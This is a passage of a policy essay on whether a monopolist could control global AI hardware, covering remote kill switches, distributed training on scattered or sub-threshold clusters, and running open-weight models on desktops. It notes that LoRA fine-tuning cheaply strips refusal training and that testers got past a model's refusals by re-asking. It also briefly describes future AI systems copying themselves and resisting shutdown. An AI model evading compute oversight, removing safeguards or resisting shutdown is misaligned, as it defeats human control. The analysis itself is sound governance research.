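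Reber mainly objects that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs. He also rejects the comparison with remote wipe on phones, because the owner chooses whether to use it. Instead, he compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

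Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the best-known of its flaws, which let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from reading their messages. This is a more worrying precedent for a monopolist than the one he describes, because the users the chip was meant to control could defeat that control themselves.

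Supporters of chip security answer that Reber confuses secret access with open rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that a location check would be transparent, under the owner's control, and run through Nvidia's existing attestation channels. CNAS makes a similar point about hardware controls in general, contrasting the Clipper chip with the security module in iPhones, which protects the customer's privacy and makes the phones less attractive to thieves.

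These replies work for location checks, but not for a monopolist's off-switch. An iPhone's security module serves its owner, and a location check that the owner controls can't disable anything. An off-switch would let the monopolist disable a chip against its owner's wishes. Announcing the switch would not reduce the damage if someone else obtained the key, so Reber's objection about a single point of failure still applies.

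Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can turn off. But the company has made some concessions on tracking, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes its openness in late 2026 to tighter export limits as a notable shift.

### Phones, consoles and gaming cards

Samsung came close to switching off a whole product in 2016. It released the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August and recalled it within weeks because some batteries caught fire. Some replacements caught fire too, and Samsung ended production in October after selling about 3 million phones. It then sent out updates that limited charging to 60 per cent. In December it announced an update for the United States that would stop the phones from charging at all.

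Samsung said that owners had returned 93 per cent of the American phones by the time it announced that update. Most owners had therefore responded to the refund, the publicity and the risk of fire before Samsung used its strongest measure. By January 2017 it had recovered 96 per cent of the phones sold worldwide, which left about 120,000 unreturned.

Even with such a dangerous product, Samsung didn't fully control delivery of the update. The American network Verizon at first refused to pass it on because some customers might be left without a phone over the holidays, and it waited until January. A monopolist would face the same problem with internet providers and data centres in countries that wanted to block its update. Phones are also easier to disable remotely than accelerators, because people want their phones to be connected, while an accelerator can do useful work without ever going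 online.

Early PlayStation 3 consoles let owners install Linux and use them as ordinary computers. In April 2010 Sony released firmware that removed this option. Owners could decline the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online services. Most of the public probably accepted it, but the US Air Force, the owner with the most computing power, kept the old firmware. It was building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of the consoles and didn't need the online services. Its main difficulty was finding replacements for consoles that broke.

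Starting with the RTX 3060 in February 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Outsiders had fully defeated this limit by May 2022. Nvidia had designed the limit into the cards before selling them, whereas a monopolist would have to add its restriction to cards that people already owned.

A block on AI work would also be harder to define than a block on mining. Many recent games use small neural networks to sharpen the picture, and these run on the same parts of the graphics card as larger AI models. Blocking all such work in firmware would disable this feature in games, but if the firmware allowed some of it, people could disguise other AI work as the permitted kind.

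### Ending drivers and blocking software

The monopolist could instead make old chips harder to use. If it controlled Nvidia, it could stop updating the drivers for older cards and remove the existing drivers from Nvidia's website. New AI software would gradually stop supporting those cards.

Chipmakers already stop updating drivers for older chips, which is a mild form of disabling them remotely. In October 2025 Nvidia released its last regular gaming drivers for two generations of cards launched from 2014 onwards, although it promised security fixes until 2028. The cards kept working with their existing drivers. A computer that runs one AI model in an isolated room can stay on the same software indefinitely.

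Legal conditions on software are weaker still. Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers has forbidden most data-centre use since 2017, but the drivers still work there. A company that fears a lawsuit may obey the licence, but a hostile state would ignore it and could write its own drivers if Nvidia's became unavailable. It would have a head start with AMD's chips, because AMD has published most of the source code for its AI software.

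Blocking the distribution of AI software would face the same difficulty as withdrawing an open-weight model, because millions of people already have copies of PyTorch, the free program many developers use to train and run models. The United States had little success restricting encryption software in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon spread abroad, and prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 1996.

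These measures would still make old hardware harder to use and discourage people with only a casual interest in AI, who make up nearly all owners of gaming cards. They would be least effective against a laboratory with good programmers, the kind of owner that might build a rival system.

### The switch as a target

Anyone who stole the private key that signs the firmware and licences could issue licences to hidden chips or turn off everyone else's chips. In February 2022 hackers stole two certificates for signing Windows software from Nvidia's network, and criminals then used them to make malware look as if it came from Nvidia. The certificates had expired and did not control chip firmware, but the theft shows that even a leading chipmaker can have its signing keys stolen.

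A hostile state has already used a management channel to disable other people's equipment. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers entered the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its satellite modems. They sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, knocking tens of thousands offline across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

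A monopolist with much better AI than anyone else might carry out such attacks itself, without the chipmaker's help or the owner's consent, by using flaws in the chips' software instead of an official switch. It would still need access to the chips. The Viasat attack worked because every modem was connected to the company's network, but a state that expected an attack could keep its chips isolated from outside networks and hold spare ones in storage.

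Accidents could be as damaging as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals cancelled flights and appointments. Technicians could repair those machines by hand. If a chip licensing service failed and nobody could restore it, chips that needed a new licence every 12 days would all stop within 12 days, and those with one-day licences would stop within a day. Longer licences would allow more time for repairs, but they would also let a thief use stolen chips for longer.

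The monopolist could leave the switch out of its own chips so that nobody could disable them remotely. Those chips would then be the most valuable to steal, so the monopolist would have to guard them physically. It would also have to persuade foreign buyers to accept chips it could turn off. China's reaction to the suspicion of a switch in the H20 suggests that its government would refuse and rely more on Huawei's chips, which the monopolist couldn't turn off.

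## What scattered hardware could train

No method of listing, buying or disabling chips would reach all of them, so a monopolist would have to tolerate some chips outside its control. The main argument that it could do so is that small holdings of chips can't train a dangerous model. That argument depends on four claims: dangerous models need very large training runs, a small cluster would take too long to finish one, people can't combine small clusters effectively, and somebody would notice if they combined enough of them.

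The MIRI draft relies on all of these when it leaves sets of chips up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Barnett sees distributed training as one of the main threats to such a scheme. It means training one model on machines in many places joined by ordinary network links, and it might let people train a dangerous model on clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

### Whether dangerous models need large training runs

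Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They set their limit of 10^24 FLOP partly by looking at existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they expected models trained with less than a third of that to be safe, given the methods of the time. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had "so far appeared to be innocuous". But this evidence covers only models built by 2025, and better methods could produce more capable models with the same computation.

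A monopolist would also care about models that threaten nobody but are good enough to compete with its own. Training those probably takes far more than 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest distributed runs at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, at about 1,000 times that. The larger figure is roughly 600 times the MIRI limit.

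Someone who starts from a finished model needs much less computing power. Developers routinely give a model further training, called post-training, to improve its reasoning or teach it a particular job. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and their developers had published many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but they want to prevent large modifications, so their draft caps post-training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. A rival that had stolen the monopolist's own model would start even further ahead.

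### How long a small cluster would take

The time a training run takes depends on the amount of computation and how fast the chips can do it:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Scher and colleagues assume 16 H100s working at 8-bit precision with 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together the chips do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table extends their calculation to other amounts and adds a more pessimistic case.

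| Training run | 16 H100s at 8-bit precision, 50% utilisation | 16 H100s at 16-bit precision, 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 7.3 days | 24 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit on post-training) | 73 days | 8 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (limit on new models) | 2 years | 6.7 years |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 40 years | 130 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 670 years |

So one small cluster is no threat to a leader whose models take 10^26 FLOP or more. It is also a poor way to reach 10^24 FLOP, because training would take two years and the methods would be two years old by the end. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are twice as fast again at 4-bit precision, which developers have begun to use for training, so 16 H100-equivalents of them might reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year.

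Post-training is the weak spot. On the draft's assumptions, an unmonitored cluster could use up the whole allowance for modifying an existing model in ten weeks, and nobody would be checking whether it then stopped. Whether that matters depends on how much 10^23 FLOP of extra training can change a good open-weight model, which nobody can reliably predict.

### Why the limit is 16, and why memory and bandwidth count

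Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise. It had to be low enough to make reaching 10^24 FLOP on unmonitored chips impractical, but high enough to spare people with a few old consoles and most hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of accelerators. It also had to be high enough to enforce, because small clusters are so hard to find. The researchers accept that the limit might have to fall to 8, which would double the times in the table but give inspectors many more clusters to find.

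The draft also caps accelerator memory at 1,280 gigabytes to hinder distributed training. In the most common form of distributed training, every site keeps a full copy of the model, so each site's memory limits the model's size. The usual training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its next update and some running averages. With these methods, a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of about 80 billion parameters. For some chips, the memory cap is the stricter limit. Sixteen H200s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine H200s unmonitored.

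Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners have networked them to do a job together. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits, so ordinary users wouldn't break the rule by accident. The third test has no minimum speed, so a thousand home computers training one model over broadband would legally be a single cluster, and a covered one if their combined computing power were high enough, though an inspector would still have to find out that they were working together.

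### Why training needs so much communication

A model is trained in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and make the change. The simplest way to share the work is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups then have to average their results before the next step, or their copies will drift apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre update one another several times a second.

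Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. Servers in an AI data centre can send one another tens of gigabytes a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is several thousand times slower. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over such home connections in the ordinary way would take around 5,000 years. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, and each would take about eight days.

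Breakdowns are the other obstacle. Because every machine waits for the rest at each step, one failure stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned the cluster and could swap in spare machines. Home computers would interrupt a run more often, since their owners turn them off whenever they like.

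Adding chips doesn't solve the problem, because more data then has to move each second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, even developers with the best data centres would struggle to use their chips efficiently in a three-month run above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. So until a few years ago, it was reasonable to assume that scattered chips were useless for training large models.

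### How newer methods reduce it

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without communicating with the others. The sites then average the changes to their copies and start again from the result. They exchange data up to 500 times less often than if they did so after every step, and the resulting model is only slightly worse.

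Later versions cut the traffic further. The sites can round the numbers they send, or send only the most important changes. They can also spread each exchange over time so that the chips keep computing while the data moves.

The saving makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt the model's performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this at anything like 10,000 sites, so the true figure could be quite different.

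DiLoCo still needs each site to hold the whole model, which rules out most gaming cards. The start-up Pluralis Research gets around this by splitting the model. Each machine holds a few layers, processes the data and passes the result to a machine with the next layers. The results are normally far too big to send over home internet, but Pluralis compresses them about a hundredfold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) still listed as an open question whether methods that split the model could save as much communication as DiLoCo does. The Pluralis run described below suggests that they can, at least for small models.

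This weakens the MIRI draft's limit on memory. If no site needs a full copy of the model, many sites can together train a model too large for any one site's memory. The limit on speed is unaffected, because splitting the model doesn't reduce the computation needed to train it.

### What distributed runs have achieved

Volunteers were already training small models together in 2021. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run from that year in which they trained a model with only 72.5 million parameters on consumer hardware in 22 days, when a standard server with eight data-centre GPUs would have taken more than three months. The table shows three later runs. The FLOP figures for the two from 2026 are estimates based on the number of parameters and the amount of text.

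| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | GPUs on several continents |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | about 5 × 10^23 | about 20 groups, each with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | about 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

The Pluralis-8B training run is the best evidence about gaming cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that anyone could join the 40-day run. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model learned almost as well as a comparison model that Pluralis trained in the normal way. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a cluster of H100s. The researchers work for Pluralis, which wants to show that its system works, but they have published their code.

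The efficiency is impressive, but the total computation was small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 9 × 10^15 useful operations per second. That is a little over half of what the MIRI draft assumes for a single cluster of 16 H100s. On those assumptions, one person with a legal, unmonitored cluster could have done the same training in about 19 days. The run passed 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would have required approval for it, but the draft's absolute limit is nearly forty times what the run used.

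Covenant-72B was much larger and came within about a factor of two of the limit. *ImportAI 449* judges it a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026. The hardware matters more here than the quality. Eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so each group was above the MIRI limit on its own. The largest public distributed run therefore shows what people can do by joining medium-sized clusters of the best chips, and is weaker evidence about what they could do with the hardware a monopolist might leave alone.

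Post-training has been distributed more widely. In a common form, the model attempts many problems and then learns from its best attempts. Producing the attempts takes most of the time, and the machines doing it need to communicate very little. In 2025 Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way to post-train a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit scattered hardware particularly well, though they note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for reasons nobody has established. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

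Leaving small holdings alone is a problem because modifying an existing model takes the least computation and is also the kind of training that scattered machines do best.

### How far it could scale

Epoch AI has published the most careful estimate of how far this could go, separating the technical question from whether anyone could gather enough chips. Epoch is fairly optimistic about the technology. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth, and Epoch calculates that better published methods might allow about 64 times as much computation over the same connections. Overlapping communication with computing might allow another factor of four. Together, these gains would bring a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute, though nobody has tried all the methods together at that scale.

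Getting the chips is harder. The largest active network Epoch found, which trained Covenant-72B, had about one three-hundredth of the useful speed of a leading data centre. Epoch may have overestimated the network's speed, because its figure is higher than the peak speed of 160 B200s at 8-bit precision, although the network may have had more members at the time.

Distributed runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest AI training runs. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The trend is a weak guide to the future, because it started from models so small that a few dozen volunteers could make a big difference. Epoch doesn't expect it to last long enough for distributed runs to reach the frontier this decade.

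Epoch takes its upper limits from two existing networks. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at about 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A network that fast could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as training GPT-4 took. This assumes that training would use the network's full speed. Pluralis-8B used about 22 per cent of its hardware's peak speed, and at that rate the total would be less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, still several times the MIRI limit. Kryś and colleagues also warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI, which is a very different kind of computation.

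The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin miners bought their equipment new, for mining. If a monopolist controlled chip production, nobody else could buy $30 billion of new accelerators, so Folding@home is the better guide to what people could do with the hardware they already have.

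### Combining clusters that are each below the limit

None of the public runs has tested the case that should worry a monopolist most, a state or rich company linking many unmonitored clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, each cluster does 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If linking clusters caused no loss of efficiency, two would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year and 40 would match GPT-4. If the loss grows as Epoch's figures suggest, matching GPT-4 would take about 100 clusters and reaching 10^26 FLOP a little over 700.

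At the MIRI draft's price, 100 clusters would cost about $50 million. Seven hundred clusters would contain about 11,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1 per cent of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025. These figures are rough because the rule for the efficiency loss comes from experiments with no more than eight sites, and large models might run into other problems. Even if the true figures are three times higher, people could probably still combine small clusters usefully. They would lose efficiency, but a state could afford the extra hardware.

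A rival would still be far behind a leading company. At this rate, it would need several thousand clusters to match in a year the computation used to train Grok 4, and by then the monopolist would be training bigger models. Kryś and colleagues argue that market leaders can also copy any improvement in distributed training and apply it to their own much larger stock of chips. They conclude that the quantity of computing power will continue to matter and that export controls will remain useful. This is somewhat reassuring for a monopolist that only wants to keep its lead, but less so for one that fears what a model of GPT-4's size might do after a few more years of progress in training methods.

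### Whether anyone would notice

What scattered hardware could train depends heavily on who organises the run. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for a company that links its own distant sites and "decentralised" for a community whose members pool their machines with nobody in charge, though most writers use the words interchangeably.

Companies mostly link distant data centres to get around shortages of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need almost as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Linking such sites doesn't make them harder to detect, and a monopolist could treat each one as an ordinary large data centre.

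Another reason volunteer projects are easy to notice is that they have to recruit. Pluralis showed the progress of its training run on a public website, and anyone could join, including an inspector. The company also hosted a service that admitted new machines and assigned them their part of the model. A government with power over Pluralis could have ended the run by ordering it to turn that service off. Kryś and colleagues say that no training network had become fully decentralised by 2025, but that some developers want to achieve this. Such a network would have no organiser to arrest and no central server to close, although its members would still need a way to find one another.

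A state that used its own small clusters wouldn't have to recruit strangers or publish anything. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns in data traffic, but he thinks a competent opponent might defeat this, and providers in a hostile state would be unlikely to help. He also suggests using intelligence agencies, which would again leave the monopolist relying on spies and informants. His remaining option is to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would mean searching more places.

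Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. He cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over the world's computers. This goes too far for now, because a distributed run on the scale of Grok 4 would still need at least hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or thousands of clusters, and would involve many people who might talk. Detection is much less certain if a government organises a run across 100 clusters in its own country.

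### Thousands of volunteers with gaming cards

Suppose a few thousand people who resent the monopoly train a model together on their gaming cards. The network that trained Pluralis-8B had the computing power of about 40 H100s. A network about four times as powerful would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the average gaming card has 3 to 6 per cent of the speed of an H100, this would take between 2,500 and 5,000 cards running day and night, or about three times as many if their owners lent them for eight hours a day.

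The volunteers would need to be fairly committed. An RTX 3060 running for a year uses about 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which in many countries costs as much as a used card. But Folding@home attracted around 280,000 GPUs at its peak in 2020, when people wanted to help with COVID-19 research, and anger at a monopoly might also attract many volunteers.

Each volunteer would be far below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but together they would break it, because the draft counts machines working on the same job as one cluster. Enforcing the limit against thousands of households would be unpleasant and slow, so a monopolist would probably go after the organisers and their servers. It might also decide not to act, because reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take 250,000 to 500,000 cards running constantly, before counting any loss from the larger number of machines, and the resulting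 model would still be well behind the best models of 2025.

### A state with 50,000 gaming cards in one building

A state that couldn't get accelerators might buy gaming cards instead. Fifty thousand of them would be less than half a per cent of the cards sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The United States has restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China since 2023 because it is fast enough to be useful for AI, but slower cards are on sale almost everywhere.

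If the cards were all RTX 4090s, they would equal about 8,300 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five days and match GPT-4's training compute in about three months. RTX 3060s would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 20 months to match GPT-4's training compute. These times are probably too short, because gaming cards lack the fast links that connect accelerators, but methods like DiLoCo would make up for some of that.

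On paper, the draft's rule easily covers this building. The rule includes hardware "not originally designed for AI uses" if people can repurpose it, and the building would exceed the limit 80 to 500 times over. The building would also be easier to spot than a data centre of the same speed, because the RTX 4090s alone would draw about 22 megawatts, nearly four times as much as H100s that could do the same work. A monopolist could therefore safely ignore gaming cards only while they stay in people's homes. It would need to watch for bulk purchases and be willing to act against the state that owned the building.

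### A few desktops with a lot of memory

The draft's limit on memory can also cover machines that are far too slow to train anything dangerous. Three 512-gigabyte Mac Studios on an office network would have 1,536 gigabytes of memory available to their graphics processors, more than 16 H100s have. If that counts as accelerator memory, which the draft doesn't specify, the office would have to declare the computers and probably move them to a monitored data centre.

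Each of these computers has perhaps 3 per cent of the speed of an H100. At 30 per cent utilisation, the three together would need more than 12 years to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than 1,200 years to reach 10^24. If training were the only concern, a monopolist could safely exempt any cluster slower than a single H100, however much memory it had, provided that the owner didn't connect it to many others. But the three desktops could also hold a finished model of about a terabyte, as large as the best open-weight models, so the exemption would be safe only if the monopolist didn't mind what people ran on exempt clusters.

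## What scattered hardware could run, and whether a monopolist could tolerate it

A few office desktops that could never train a dangerous model may still be able to run one. Barnett thinks monitoring every small cluster able to run such a model may be prohibitively difficult once somebody has built it.

### How many machines can hold a large model

Barnett's figure of about one terabyte for the top open-weight models is too low for the largest, Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in 2026. Moonshot's description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot already uses a compressed format with about 4 bits per parameter.

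Users can shrink a model further by rounding its parameters more coarsely (quantisation), though this makes its answers worse. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* lists the memory that several versions need. The table divides those figures by the memory of common hardware and adds Barnett's one terabyte and a small model for comparison.

| Model | Memory needed | RTX 3060s | RTX 4090s | 512 GB Mac Studios | H100s |
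|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,600 GB | 134 | 67 | 4 | 20 |
| One-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 84 | 42 | 2 | 13 |
| Kimi K3, 2-bit version | 880 GB | 74 | 37 | 2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3, smallest 1-bit version | 610 GB | 51 | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, 4-bit | about 24 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, but that is advice for a company with many customers. One patient user needs far fewer.

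K3 as released is too big for the 1,280 gigabytes that the MIRI draft allows an unmonitored cluster, but the 2-bit version fits easily. The limit would have to fall to about 600 gigabytes to exclude the smallest version.

### How fast it would run

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the machine has to read the parameters it needs from memory. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can generate text, as the programmer Simon Willison explains. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up about 58 gigabytes. A top Mac Studio can read 819 gigabytes a second, so four of them could in theory generate about 56 tokens a second if they shared the work perfectly.

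Linked machines lose much of their combined speed exchanging results. MindStudio, a software company, describes a test in which four linked Mac Studios ran Moonshot's K3 at about 14.7 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read and adds up to 1.3 million tokens a day. An older Moonshot model with a trillion parameters ran at 21.6 tokens a second on two Mac Studios and 28.3 on four, according to AppleInsider. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025), the review that reported that test, put the price of the machines at just under $40,000. A criminal gang could afford that, and the machines would use about as much electricity as a kettle.

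Gaming cards in one room could probably reach a similar speed. In separate homes they would be much slower, because each token would have to travel over the internet from card to card. With 67 cards and 30 milliseconds per step, one token would take two seconds. In 2022, the volunteer project Petals ran a 176-billion-parameter model this way at about one token a second.

Owners can also leave most of a model on disk and load only the parts each token needs. Willison (2026) describes people running a trillion-parameter model on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory, and a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. K3 would be even slower. On a laptop whose drive reads 6 gigabytes a second, it could take nearly three hours to produce a 1,000-token answer.

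### How far one gaming card trails the frontier

Most people who own a gaming card have only one, so they can run only small models. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models trailed by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test.

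| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not fully independent, because the combined index included the other two tests. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. It also assumed that users would give the model only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and longer jobs need more memory.

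Going by the list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch had not repeated this comparison by late November 2026. The more recent figures come mostly from bloggers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 gigabytes and so fits on an RTX 4090, scored 46. These scores are for uncompressed models, and a 4-bit copy typically loses one to three points. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant found that the best local model of April 2026 also ran nearly three times as fast on one such laptop as the best one of September 2024.

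In August 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that a newer 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, had scored 52. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released two months earlier, scored 51. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models of any size had trailed closed ones by about four months since January. If GLM-5.2 trailed by the same amount, the best one-card model was about six months behind the frontier. This figure is rough because it combines two different measures, but it suggests the gap has not grown since 2025.

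A small difference in test scores can mean a large difference in usefulness. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis compares Qwen3.6 27B, which solved 77.2 per cent of the programming problems in a common test, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 88.6 per cent. The small model failed twice as often. The difference would probably be larger on a job with many steps, where one failure can spoil everything after it.

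All these lags come from a world in which companies keep training new open models on large clusters. A monopolist that controlled those clusters could stop most of that training. Leftover hardware would then keep running models published before the monopoly, along with any stolen or secretly trained ones. The gap would probably widen, but people would keep the abilities those models already had.

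### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Anyone can copy the files and run them on a private machine. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, K3 would take about a day and a half to download and Qwen3.6 27B about 20 minutes.

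Restricting the weights to a small group may not help for long. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating.

Barnett explains why deletion would be hard to verify even for a model that never left its developer. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even complete training records wouldn't rule out theft, because someone could have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as a chip's power use. Extracting them this way would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. So a monopolist that forced a rival to hand over its model could never be certain that the rival hadn't kept a copy.

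Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a model whose weights nobody can now withdraw. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It used the time for safety tests with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone modify it. Eight RTX 4090s could hold this version at 4 bits per parameter.

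### What a little further training adds

Owners of open weights can also change the model cheaply. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If one of the model's tables of numbers, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the owner trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the owner trains about 260,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4 per cent as many.

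Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes roughly 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 could do in about nine hours. The MIRI draft doesn't require approval until a run reaches 10^22 FLOP, about 6,000 times as much.

The model's refusal of harmful requests is the easiest thing to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), using one GPU and less than $200. AISI also finds that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

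Adding knowledge to a model is harder. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained without text about dangerous biology still resisted learning the subject after 300 million tokens of further training on it. But the model could use the same information when someone put it in the question. A monopolist could filter its own models' training data this way, which would make them somewhat less useful, but it couldn't do this to models that others had already published.

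### The case for controlling inference too

Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country because a superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is broader, and includes any model that can cause a catastrophe directly, help substantially to build one that can, or be modified to do either. If such a model fits on a small cluster, the monopolist has to control small clusters. If it fits on one gaming card, the monopolist would have to deal with cards in more than 100 million homes.

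Some models might not need a human user. Barnett discusses future systems that could copy themselves to new servers, obtain computing power and resist attempts to shut them down. Such a system could run on poorly secured leftover machines, whether or not their owners approved. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to damage electronics, and thinks even these might fail.

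The argument for zero tolerance is strongest for a superintelligence that nobody can control, since a single one might end human civilisation. It is weaker for a model like GLM-5.3, which people have to direct and has so far caused no such disaster. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. They would also let people keep using existing models, which they don't consider catastrophically dangerous. Zero tolerance therefore makes sense only above some level of capability, and nobody knows how to determine that level.

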